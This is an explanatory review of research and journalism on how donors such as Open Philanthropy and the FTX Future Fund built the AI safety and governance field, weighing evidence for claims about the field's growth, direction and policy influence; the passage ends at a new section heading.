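# How researchers and journalists have studied philanthropy's part in building AI safety and governance

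## The donors, the field and three claims about their influence

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. AI governance is work on laws, standards and institutions that could steer how companies and states build and use AI. A few wealthy donors paid for much of the early work in both fields. The most important was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

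Since 2022 social scientists have studied the community that grew up around this money, and since 2023 reporters have traced donor-funded advisers and organisations in Washington. Readers of this work can easily confuse three claims, even though a person can accept any one and doubt the others: that the money made the field bigger, that it changed what the field studies and believes, and that it changed what governments did.

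### The ideas behind the grants

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members compare causes before they compare charities, as Open Philanthropy did. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists its criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and how much more progress money could buy. A cause that hardly anyone else funds can do well by these criteria, and in 2015 hardly anyone funded work on the risks of advanced AI.

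Two further ideas made AI look important as well as neglected. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. If the future could hold far more people than are alive today, even a slight cut in the chance of extinction might do more good than a large benefit to people alive now. Not everyone in the field reasons this way. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades can worry about it without holding any view about distant generations. Coefficient Giving bases its public case on incentives, arguing that companies collect the rewards of more capable AI at once, while the risks are uncertain, further off and borne by other people.

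The AI ethics community, made up of researchers and advocates, concentrates on documented present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse. Observers often portray it as a rival to the AI safety community. This rivalry explains why donor influence is so contentious, since the money may have shifted research towards extinction and away from harms that people already suffer, rather than only paying for more researchers.

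The donors' main method was field-building, which means deliberately growing a research or policy field by paying for people, training, institutions and meeting places. A donor might fund fellowships and a yearly conference, for example, without commissioning particular findings, and hope that the people who meet through them go on to do work that nobody could have specified in advance. The donor's influence on that work is hard to measure because the results may take a decade to appear and depend on people who make their own decisions.

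### A short history of the donors

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving dates the start of Open Philanthropy's AI work to 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT, and writes that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving has the most reason to make this claim about the field's growth.

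A second large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, arrived in 2022. He was then a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and committed money to EA and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund, part of the exchange's charitable foundation. The fund backed organisations, research, media projects and individuals, many of them in EA and longtermist circles. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Later that month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and during 2023 discussion of AI as a threat to human existence moved from specialist web forums into newspapers. Policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic began asking the AI safety community for advice.

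The FTX Future Fund, one of the field's biggest donors, collapsed in November 2022, within weeks of the release of ChatGPT, which drew wide public attention to AI. A simple comparison of the field before and after 2022 therefore can't separate the effect of the lost funding from that of the surge in public interest.

By the time Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across more than a dozen causes, including AI. It changed its name partly because it wanted to work with other donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that those donors had contributed more than $300 million over the previous two years, mostly for global health, which suggests that the AI grants still relied heavily on Tuna and Moskovitz. That may change if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding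 wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if they do. Outside scrutiny of the AI companies would then depend in part on their stock market value.

### What each claim needs

Growth is the easiest claim to document. Grant records give amounts, dates and recipients, which a researcher can compare with counts of people, organisations or papers. The comparison can show that the money and the field grew together, but not what would have happened without the money. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a 2017 report for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser judged that ordinary supporters had driven the early growth of American environmentalism more than philanthropists had. Someone who saw only the grant records would credit foundations with the movement,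 because they supplied seed capital to virtually every environmental organisation that started in the 1960s and early 1970s. Yet large donors seem to have helped with a negligible share of the roughly 12,000 local events that made up the first Earth Day in 1970, and the Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members to 246,000 between 1960 and 1985.

A claim that donors changed a field's direction needs a comparison to support it. Donors tend to fund people whose views they already like, so a grantee who worries about extinction may have worried about it long before receiving any money. To tell influence from selection, a researcher has to look at similar people or groups who did not get the money, or at the same group before and after it did. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis has made a before-and-after argument about the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. According to the Niskanen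 Center's summary of her work, philanthropy shifted the NAACP from its early focus on lynching and mob violence towards lawsuits over education. The argument depends on that early focus, because the same grants would be weak evidence of influence if the NAACP had put school lawsuits first all along.

Claims about influence on policy need the most exact evidence. If a Senate office has an adviser on a donor-funded fellowship, such as those of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and a bill appears that the donor would welcome, a researcher still has to trace the path between them: what the adviser wrote or argued, who took it up, where the text or the vote changed, and who else was pushing for the same thing. Environmentalism again shows why this is necessary. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 led to the rule that federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major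 projects, and lawsuits under it have become one of the movement's main tools. By Muehlhauser's account, the big environmental groups played basically no role in passing it. Senator Henry Jackson, a long-time conservationist, came up with the bill in 1968, and the vague language on impact statements that later proved so important was nearly left out of the final version. The movement was growing when the law passed, and the law suited it, but it would have been wrong to infer that the movement was responsible for the law.

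### Teles and the conservative lawyers

Scholars had met these difficulties in other fields well before they came up in research on AI. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the political scientist Steven Teles studied American conservatives who found, from the 1970s on, that winning elections did little to undo liberal gains in the law. They turned instead to law schools, professional networks and the courts, and foundations funded much of this work.

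Teles drew on interviews with leading figures and previously unavailable papers from five organisations, including the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers and students, and the John M. Olin Foundation, a major donor. Olin gave him free access to its archives, according to the Washington Examiner's review *Justice for All?*. Teles found a process of trial and error. Internal papers are especially useful for seeing this because people wrote them before they knew the outcome, whereas people looking back on a success tend to see a plan in it.

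According to Muehlhauser's summary of the book, the first conservative public-interest law firms organised themselves by region and relied on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention favoured their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz described these failures in a report for the Scaife Foundation. He urged conservatives to organise by issue, move close to Washington, depend less on business and compete for the universities. Many foundations changed course. Two later firms, the Center for Individual Rights and the Institute for Justice, brought significant cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them. None of the first firms came close to that record. Conservative donors spent heavily on both generations of firms, including millions of dollars on the first, so money alone cannot account for the difference.

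They had more success from the start with law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. Between 1985 and 1989 Olin and other conservative foundations put at least $4.45 million into it, and Olin-funded programmes opened at Stanford, Columbia, Berkeley and other leading law schools. But the ideas also had an appeal apart from the money. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that he got tenure for pointing out, in bankruptcy law, that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, considered Teles's most important finding to be that legal change needs a supply of trained advocates, law firms and judges as well as public demand for reform. Foundations can pay for much of that supply.

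Documents and interviews could show that the law and economics movement set out to reach judges and that judges came, but finding out whether those judges then ruled differently required statistics. Henry Manne, the movement's chief organiser, ran an intensive two-week economics course for federal judges from 1976, with money from business and conservative foundations. By 1990, forty per cent of federal judges had attended. Farrell (2018), in *Law and Economics*, described how researchers used freedom-of-information requests to George Mason University to learn which judges had taken the course. The economists Ash, Chen and Naidu linked those attendance records to published appeal-court opinions and a million criminal sentencing decisions in *Ideas Have Consequences* (2024), published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026.

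Ash and colleagues compared each judge's rulings before and after the course, then compared the change with that of other judges in the same court and year. The organisers had little chance to pick judges who already shared their views, because they admitted applicants first come, first served and for years had more applicants than places. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled more often against regulatory agencies and imposed more severe criminal sentences. Ash and colleagues could not completely rule out that judges attended when their views were already changing, and follow-up courses may account for part of the effect. Still, this is about as good as evidence of donor influence gets. It covers both direction and policy, because these judges' decisions are law. It also depends on an unusual group, since few other people who take a donor-funded course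 leave a long public record of signed and dated decisions.

### Bartley and the forests

In his 2007 article *How Foundations Shape Social Movements*, the sociologist Tim Bartley studied donors who acted together on forest certification, a system in which independent bodies vouch for timber from well-managed forests. Elkind's sociology dissertation, *How Foundations' Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement* (2015), sets out Bartley's argument in detail. Bartley defines field-building as bringing actors with different interests and ideologies into routine contact, under a common frame of reference, "in pursuit of an at least partially shared project". Foundations built the certification field by coordinating their grants, linking organisations that had not worked together and promoting a view of which actions were appropriate.

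Earlier scholars had mostly asked whether foundations tame protest movements by favouring their moderate wing. Bartley found that foundations did prefer moderates but also funded groups that used disruptive tactics, and that the moderates then used the disruption to their advantage. He also found that new organisations entered the field with no direct tie to the funders. This complicates any test of direction, because comparing organisations with and without grants will understate the donors' influence if the donors shaped the field that both belong to.

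Grantmakers' own recollections are consistent with this account. Candid's *Managing a Funder Collaborative*, a case study for foundation staff, describes how a Ford Foundation grantmaker named Korten invited a colleague from the Pew Charitable Trusts to an early meeting of certification groups. The colleague asked whether the groups meant to reach a small set of consumers or to change how the mainstream timber industry worked. They chose the mainstream, and Korten concluded that she would need more partners, so she approached the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the MacArthur Foundation. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sustainable Forestry* says the fund paid for outreach to educate grassroots forest advocates "who might otherwise have been hostile". Such statements are good evidence of what donors intended but weaker evidence of what the grants achieved, since a foundation that tells its own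 history has little reason to dwell on what would have happened anyway.

Elkind adopted Bartley's definition but criticised his design. She argued that Bartley looked only at grants for certification itself, and so missed grants that helped the campaign indirectly. She also said that he hadn't sorted the grants systematically by what they paid for, and that coordination was the only thing he covered that foundations do besides giving money. She classified 8,103 grants that five large foundations made between 1990 and 2005, and also used interviews and archives. Her case was the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates from 179 countries agreed that population policy must advance women's rights, not just lower birth rates.

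Elkind found that research grants to institutions outside the women's health movement strengthened its case with governments, and that foundation staff used their own standing to get campaigners into the official UN process. Even funders who resisted the movement's ideas ended up helping to spread them. She concluded that foundations' support was instrumental at critical junctures, though they were not the most important actors. She could not have reached so precise a judgement by adding up grants to the winning side.

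### A funder studies the technique

Open Philanthropy had a practical interest in such histories. It commissioned accounts of philanthropy's part in nuclear nonproliferation and in the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs, and it funded further work through a grant to the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation. Muehlhauser's report was part of this programme. He chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and he named AI as the area where Open Philanthropy was most likely to apply the lessons soon.

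Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that most of the obvious methods of building a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, have been tried and often work. His typical case was the John A. Hartford Foundation, which by 2012 had made 560 grants worth $451 million to build up American geriatric medicine. He also studied failures, including cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. Early advocates of both appealed to the general public before they had done much science, and they disparaged established researchers in neighbouring fields, who shut them out. Muehlhauser thought this might have stunted both fields, though he acknowledged that the doubtful feasibility of the ideas could be the whole explanation.

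The report's evidence is uneven, as Muehlhauser acknowledges. He examined bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields quickly, and he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. For that case he relied mainly on Teles, whose book he thought was perhaps the most impressive of the more than fifty histories he had read or skimmed. He repeated Teles's warning that imitators should not copy the conservatives' organisations exactly.

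Bioethics is Muehlhauser's most detailed case, and it shows what a funder of a very young field might hope for. Until the 1960s American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but they gave the subject little attention. The Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations helped pay for the first research centres, where theologians and philosophers worked on it full-time. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars were available, and they shaped early laws and rulings. They also wrote the textbooks, because the medical profession had not developed its own teaching materials. In 1972 a survey found no American medical school that required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 per cent did. Muehlhauser estimated that the funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thought the field would have grown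 much more slowly without them, "but it's hard to know for sure".

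## The 2024 study of AI safety's epistemic culture

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, met a tight-knit group of people from outside the mainstream at academic and industry events on AI. She had been meeting them for years when Sam Bankman-Fried put his cryptocurrency money behind them in 2022. In Hendrix's podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), she recalled wondering what so much new capital would do for a group whose members were already well placed to have influence.

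In April 2024, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which argues that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". They studied how this community develops and maintains itself through social, intellectual and organisational practices, focusing on web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their work is mainly relevant to the claim that donors changed the field's direction, because if these practices shape what people in the field believe, whoever funds the practices has some influence on those beliefs.

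Early on, Ahmed asked her co-authors why the community would have been worth studying if it fell apart within a year. Her own answer was that they would still learn how periods of AI hype work, and what people can come to believe and build careers on without much criticism. So the team, unlike most historians of philanthropy, chose its subject before anyone knew whether the movement would succeed. But it finished the article after FTX had failed and ChatGPT had brought AI risk into the newspapers, and the introduction takes the community's success as its starting point. In another interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed gave a different account of how she came to the subject. She had been following talk of a US-China AI arms race and noticed it turning into talk of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

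### Epistemic communities and epistemic cultures

Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They credit a 2022 paper by Schopmans, but the political scientist Peter Haas had made the idea well known decades earlier through his work on how Mediterranean governments came to cooperate against pollution. For Haas, an epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project. He wanted to explain what governments did, and he could compare countries because such experts' access to decision-making varied between them. In a 1989 article, he found that the countries where the experts gained access became the strongest supporters of the clean-up plan.

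The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina made "epistemic culture" a standard term with her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures*. She used it to mean the everyday arrangements by which people in a field come to know what they know, which she studied by observing two sciences at length. Particle physicists worked in huge collaborations and spent much of their effort studying the errors of their own detectors. Molecular biologists worked in small laboratories, and when a procedure failed, they usually tried a variation without finding out why. Comparing the two made each field's habits easier to see, since a researcher who had watched only the physicists might have assumed that all scientists were as preoccupied with error.

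Neither concept is pejorative. ANU RegNet's event notice *AI governance and epistemic community theory* describes a talk in which the speaker used a refined version of Haas's theory to help policymakers decide when to defer to AI experts. The speaker also argued that policymakers should assume that researchers who fear superintelligent AI are broadly right. Ahmed and colleagues used the same theory to ask how those researchers came to share their beliefs and why outsiders had started to listen to them.

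### What the study rests on

Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*) that the team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund to find out who did AI safety work. Very early on they also looked at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. In the article they call their work an analysis of the community's "landscape". The study appears to rest on public documents, since most of the material in its four sites is open to anyone with a web browser and the team mentions no interviews or fieldwork in the abstract or introduction.

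The article opens with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows debates on web forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends free hours reading safety papers posted online. Ahmed and colleagues consider the story close to the real path of many people in the field. It conveys their argument well, but it isn't a case that anyone could check.

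Starting from one donor's grants also risks overstating how central money is to the field, because researchers will mostly find people whom that donor paid or might have paid. They could easily miss someone who worried about dangerous AI while on an ordinary university salary. The team widened its search to forums and research papers, which should have reduced the problem.

Ahmed has interviewed people in the field, but apparently for a different project. A seminar notice from Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy (CITP) lists two collaborations with the same four colleagues, one on the epistemic culture of AI safety and one on the working practices of people in alignment, the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. On Overthink, Ahmed spoke of "a whole study" in which the team asked people what working on alignment means, which matches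 the project on working practices.

UCLA DataX describes Ahmed as a careful ethnographer, and she interviewed people in China for her doctorate on the social credit system. But the 2024 article doesn't appear to be an ethnography, which requires long observation of people in their own setting. Ahmed often names the anthropologist Diana Forsythe as her model. Forsythe did years of fieldwork in AI laboratories and asked what people there thought they were doing when they did AI, which a researcher can't learn from a job board. Ahmed kept meeting people in clothes with effective altruist branding who told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas and just liked the community, which nobody could have learned from a forum's most popular posts.

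### Forums and career advice

Ahmed and colleagues treat web forums and career advising as one activity, online community-building. Newcomers can debate others on the forums, and 80,000 Hours helps them turn their interest into a job. Its website lets visitors sort job listings by cause, and it ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Open Philanthropy used similar criteria to choose what to fund. In Ahmed's summary, 80,000 Hours originally argued that everybody was working on AI ethics and nobody on existential risk, so a newcomer could do more good in the neglected field. Its recommended employers have since come to include Microsoft and the British government as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed objects that this early argument no longer holds, because AI safety has received too much money to be called neglected.

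By her account, philanthropies and individual tech billionaires fund the community very well, but it also relies on a lot of unpaid work. Grant records wouldn't show that work, just as they wouldn't show who organised the local events of the first Earth Day. If volunteers write much of what attracts newcomers, donors deserve less credit for the field's growth than their spending suggests. But many of those volunteers may have found the forums through advice or a campus group that a donor paid for. To separate the effects of volunteer work and funding, a researcher would have to ask people how they came to join the community.

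Forums also bring in people whose beliefs differ from the founders'. Most of Ahmed's interviewees struck her as earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Many seemed to want a place where they could discuss these worries and be taken seriously, which suggests a cause of the community's closeness that has little to do with donors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and so shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Anyone who found academic habits a burden had reason to build forums elsewhere even without a billionaire's money, and grants may have widened a separation that already existed.

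### Forecasts

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, or how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. These estimates matter to people choosing a career, because someone who expects decisive advances within five years has a reason to change jobs now. They also spread easily beyond the community. According to Hendrix, at one of the AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer hosted for experts, Schumer went round the room asking people for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will end in disaster. Hendrix did not suggest that any of the answers changed a senator's vote or the text of a bill.

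Ahmed also pointed to polling organisations that the community has created to survey the public about AI and extinction, whose results reach journalists and policymakers. She says this doesn't distort the purpose of polling, since the community uses polls, think tanks and nonprofits as their designers intended and as other groups always have. This is a fair concession, and it makes the forecasts weaker evidence of a special culture, because economists, epidemiologists and defence analysts also gain influence by giving officials numbers about the future.

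She objects to the content because she thinks lawmakers have little time, and time spent on speculative dangers is time not spent on harms they could reduce now with methods they can test. She would like someone to ask the leading figures in public what society stands to lose if they are wrong. She is also curious what people who expect either utopia or disaster within three to five years will say when that time has passed. Unlike most of the community's products, dated forecasts can be checked by anyone.

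### Research papers

Research in this community often appears first on a web forum, without peer review. Others build on it quickly, and Ahmed put the pace down to the urgency people feel. Work that moves this fast may be checked less carefully. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tested this on a small scale by coding ten alignment papers for signs of careful practice. Nine had a substantive discussion of their limitations. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so few of them the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. The pilot also included no papers from other branches of machine learning, so it can't show whether weak checking is specific to AI safety or common across the discipline.

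Ahmed and colleagues write that the community's research and policy proposals "have converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and do not engage with work outside its ideological and disciplinary boundaries. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) later quoted this sentence in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Convergence is a change over time, so to establish it, someone would need to sort the proposals of, say, 2016 and 2023 by the same rules and find less variety in the later set.

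The FTX Future Fund's grants included money to release computer science professors from a term's teaching so that they could do research. Ahmed said that some of them thought of it as just another grant and never looked into the ideas behind it. She also credited the community with helping to create pools of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, the American government agency that funds much university research. A professor with a free term might change direction by taking up a new subject or might do more of the old one, and the grant would look the same in the records either way.

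### Prize competitions

Prizes reach people whom career advice doesn't, because entrants need no job, degree or contacts. They only have to answer the sponsor's question, though a strong answer requires reading a lot of the community's earlier writing. Donors play a more direct part here than in the other three sites, because whoever provides the money can set the question and choose the judges.

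The FTX Future Fund's contest illustrates how a donor can draw attention to a question without dictating the answer. In September 2022 the fund published its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe, and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change those numbers substantially. The fund collapsed before it could pay out, and Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023. Entrants could have won the FTX money by showing that the danger was far smaller than the fund believed. But whatever answer they reached, graduate students who spent that autumn on the probability of extinction had less time for other problems, such as biased hiring software.

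### Is it one community?

Most readers could easily confirm that these practices exist, but showing that they bind people into what Ahmed and colleagues call "one coherent" community requires more evidence. Researchers across machine learning use forums, enter contests and post papers before review, so these practices distinguish AI safety only if another group uses them less or differently. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth, although Knorr Cetina's method depended on a second case for comparison.

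Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, told Hendrix that she belongs to a community of social scientists who study AI, and that "AI ethics" might be the right label for it. Its members share values and have their own ideas of good evidence, and Burrell filled the issue by asking around for unpublished papers. By the study's definition, they might well be an epistemic community too. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, thought the groups differed because practical, socially minded work on AI lacked the money, attention and coherence of its rivals, and was "not speaking with one voice". He may be right, and a study of both groups could have shown it.

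The boundary of the community is also uncertain, because defining it by funding, social ties or beliefs gives three different memberships. The professors who took FTX money without asking about its purpose belong to the donor's network, but nothing suggests that they share the donor's values. The people in branded clothing belong socially but reject some of the beliefs, and someone who has never had a grant may hold all of those beliefs after reading a book. Surveys are a better guide than web pages to how far people in the field agree.

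Haas's definition also requires members to share a policy project. On Overthink, Ahmed called the community very divided over regulation. Some members want to halt AI development until proper safeguards exist, while others go to work at the AI companies. By Haas's standard, these people might form two communities or none. Ahmed added that those who want to halt development are not particularly well funded. If grantmakers consistently preferred people who would work alongside the companies, they shaped the balance of opinion in the field even if they changed nobody's mind. Checking this would require grant totals for each camp and an estimate of how many people in each had asked for money.

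Ahmed and colleagues would probably reply to the complaint about a missing comparison group that they set out to describe the community. They state their objective as "a rich analytical description" and present the article as a first map for others to build on. This is a good answer, because an accurate account of how a movement recruits is useful in itself and helps later researchers decide where to look. But the answer does not cover their causal claims that the practices sustain the community, and that the spread of its members through industry, academia and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI".

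### From community to influence

Ahmed and colleagues take the press coverage and official interest of 2023 as signs of influence, but the release of ChatGPT shortly before could also explain some of that attention. On Overthink, Ahmed said that these ideas would not have catapulted into public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars in the community's philanthropies. But she also said in the same conversation that many sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became very concerned when they saw what ChatGPT could do. If the product alone could convert sceptics, some of the attention would have come without any donors, and a description of forums and prizes is not enough to estimate how much.

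Ahmed noted that by 2024, after the fall of FTX, the community was bigger than ever. This is some evidence that Bankman-Fried's money in particular did not hold it together, but not that donors in general were unimportant, because Open Philanthropy kept funding the community.

Ahmed also told UCLA DataX that roughly a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from the AI safety field. Her co-author Klaudia Jaźwińska thinks this misrepresents what experts believe. A fifth is a lot for a group that Ahmed calls niche, but editors pick people for these lists because they are prominent, and someone can become prominent by founding a company or winning a major scientific prize as well as by receiving a grant. The figure would be more informative about donors if it separated the people they had supported from the rest.

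Metcalf read the study as showing "a very deliberate effort to change the course of science". The effort is well documented, and grantmakers have often announced it themselves, but the study doesn't establish whether science changed course as a result. Prize competitions could support a stronger test than the other three sites, because researchers can compare winners with losers. A researcher could follow entrants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a prize for five years to see what they worked on. The two groups would have started with much the same interests and ability, so a lasting difference between them would be hard to explain without the money. This test would resemble the comparison that Ash and colleagues made between judges.

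### How the journal reviewed it

The study came out on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday edited by Burrell and Metcalf. In their opening essay, *Introduction for the special issue* (2024), they argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what researchers can publish in mainstream computer science. The special issue was partly a remedy for this. Burrell told Hendrix that she knew of many papers about power in AI that were "not really finding a home", including one of her own that a conference had rejected, so she looked for others in the same position.

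The contributors then reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf said that he and Burrell had asked them about their earlier reviews and had thought hard about how to run a supportive one. Many of those reviewers had apparently objected that the papers named power, seemed too negative about the research community, or generalised too much about people. Metcalf considered this unfair to what he called empirical papers with historical and sociological evidence. He was proud of the unusual process and saw it as a way to push back against a field that tolerates only limited criticism of itself.

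He did not say which papers had drawn which complaint, so this one may not have been accused of over-generalising, but that complaint fits it best. Reviewers who share a paper's outlook know the literature and can greatly improve its argument, but they are less likely than an unsympathetic reader to ask whether other researchers behave the same way, particularly when the obvious comparison is with their own group. Ahmed has pointed out that the AI safety community circulates research without peer review. Her study was peer reviewed, but its reviewers also came from a fairly small circle.

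Someone who had not worked on the study posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, thinking others might find it interesting. A reader replied that the text was hard to read and listed what had been done without making the findings clear. The complaint has some merit, because "These communities have merged" is an interpretation of a large amount of material, and it is difficult to name an observation that would have proved it wrong.

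### What later papers take from it

The study has become a standard reference for criticism of AI safety. Some authors cite a 14-page preprint that the team posted in November 2023, five months before the journal article. Two papers from 2026 show the study's current influence.

For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed and interviewed researchers about the use of human subjects. In their review of earlier work, they write that scholars have criticised AI safety's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism for fostering "ideological homogeneity" and excluding outsiders. They cite the 2023 version together with an article by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, which traces the ideas behind AGI to older utopian movements. Their summary accurately reports what critics have argued, but it is not a measurement of homogeneity. A study of shared practices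 starts from what people have in common, so it is poorly suited to gauging how much their views vary. Not everyone Ahmed interviewed was an effective altruist or a longtermist, which counts against any strong claim of homogeneity.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that AI safety research leaves out racism and its harm to Black people. They use the 2024 study to describe AI safety researchers as a community with shared commitments, shared methods and "overlapping funding networks". This goes further than the study's abstract, which says that the communities overlap. Ahmed and colleagues do write about FTX money and sizable donations, so it is reasonable to suspect shared funding. Showing that the funding networks overlap would require mapping which donors funded which groups and how many groups had several donors in common.

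Silva and Oduro also cite the study when they write that AI safety has grown to dominate AI governance and evaluation, but a text from November 2023 can't show what dominates in 2026. Their own analysis of 69,290 conference papers, in which safety's share rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent between 2020 and 2025, is better evidence of growth than anything in the study. Still, 6.4 per cent of papers is some way from dominance, and the count alone isn't evidence about donors. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* similarly applies the 2023 text to the present when it credits Ahmed and colleagues with describing a culture that "drives much of today's research" and policymaking.

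Ahmed's later work has a firmer basis, because a critic can rescore the papers it examined. Smart and colleagues, with Ahmed as second author, studied what alignment researchers mean by human values. They picked four highly cited papers, collected 576 others from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that dealt seriously with values. They read these themselves and scored each against fixed questions, such as whether it defined value at all and whether it treated value as one thing or many. Most of the papers offered no definition and used people's stated preferences as a stand-in.

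The result supports the earlier complaint about narrow technical solutions, but makes it less certain that donors contributed to that narrowness. All four papers that Smart and colleagues started with came from AI companies, which use these methods to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Many of the researchers who cite them may have no connection to effective altruism. Smart and colleagues quote another critic, Dai, who thinks financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". If Dai is right, researchers might have settled on the same narrow methods without any philanthropy, because those were the methods companies could sell.

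## Studies of texts and ideas in effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruists argued on public web forums for years before Open Philanthropy began its AI work in 2015. Many of those posts are still online, with dates and often real names, so researchers can check what effective altruists believed before that funding began. Scholars have read the posts alongside books, grant records and manifestos, and have come to quite different conclusions about the movement.

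### Two versions of effective altruism

During effective altruism's first decade, most outsiders knew it for malaria nets. In 2022 one of its founders, the philosopher William MacAskill, published *What We Owe the Future*, a popular book about longtermism, and many journalists and academics concluded that effective altruists had drifted away from poverty, with encouragement from Silicon Valley billionaires. Gleiberman (2023) disagreed. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, she argued that the movement's leaders had put existential risk first from the beginning and had kept up two versions of effective altruism, a public one about helping the global poor and a core one about AI and the far future.

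Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's online spaces without joining in. She collected more than 12,000 texts and used 4,836 of them for the paper, most of them from 2006 to 2022. They include 1,197 items from three forums, as well as blogs, syllabuses, tax forms and web pages from more than 233 organisations. She recovered some deleted pages from internet archives. She chose not to interview members because the Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement, coaches people on how to talk to outsiders. She expected members to be franker with each other.

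Her main finding is that the public and core members understood the same words differently. To the public, "impartiality" meant that a child's life matters equally wherever the child is born. To core members, it meant mainly that people matter equally whenever they live, which led towards longtermism. "Evidence" meant randomised trials to the public, but core members used the word for estimates of expected value that rested partly on subjective guesses. A newcomer could therefore shift their focus from bed nets to AI without giving up any of their principles.

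The founders' biographies support her point about timing. Toby Ord came up with the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007, while he was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford. Members of Giving What We Can pledged a tenth of their income to fight poverty, and Bostrom helped to create its first logo. Ord credits Jason Matheny with introducing him to the health statistics that let donors compare charities. By 2006 Matheny was already presenting the prevention of existential risks as the cheapest way to save lives. Nick Beckstead, who led the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, talked to the press about poverty while he was writing a doctoral thesis on the far future.

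All of this happened before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme, which counts against the idea that large donors gave the movement its interest in AI, though they could still have strengthened one side of the movement. Gleiberman also traced the funding and found that Open Philanthropy offered university lecturers roughly $30,000 to $50,000 to create courses on effective altruism or longtermism. She describes a 17-year-old who, within a year of getting involved, had received work experience at Bostrom's institute, an internship, a free summer programme, a full undergraduate scholarship, a $50,000 fellowship and a grant to leave school early and study in Oxford. The case is a vivid example of field-building and is hard to explain as a side effect of a campaign against malaria, but it is little evidence of how many others had the same offers, or how many of them went on to work on AI.

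### Concealment or several causes?

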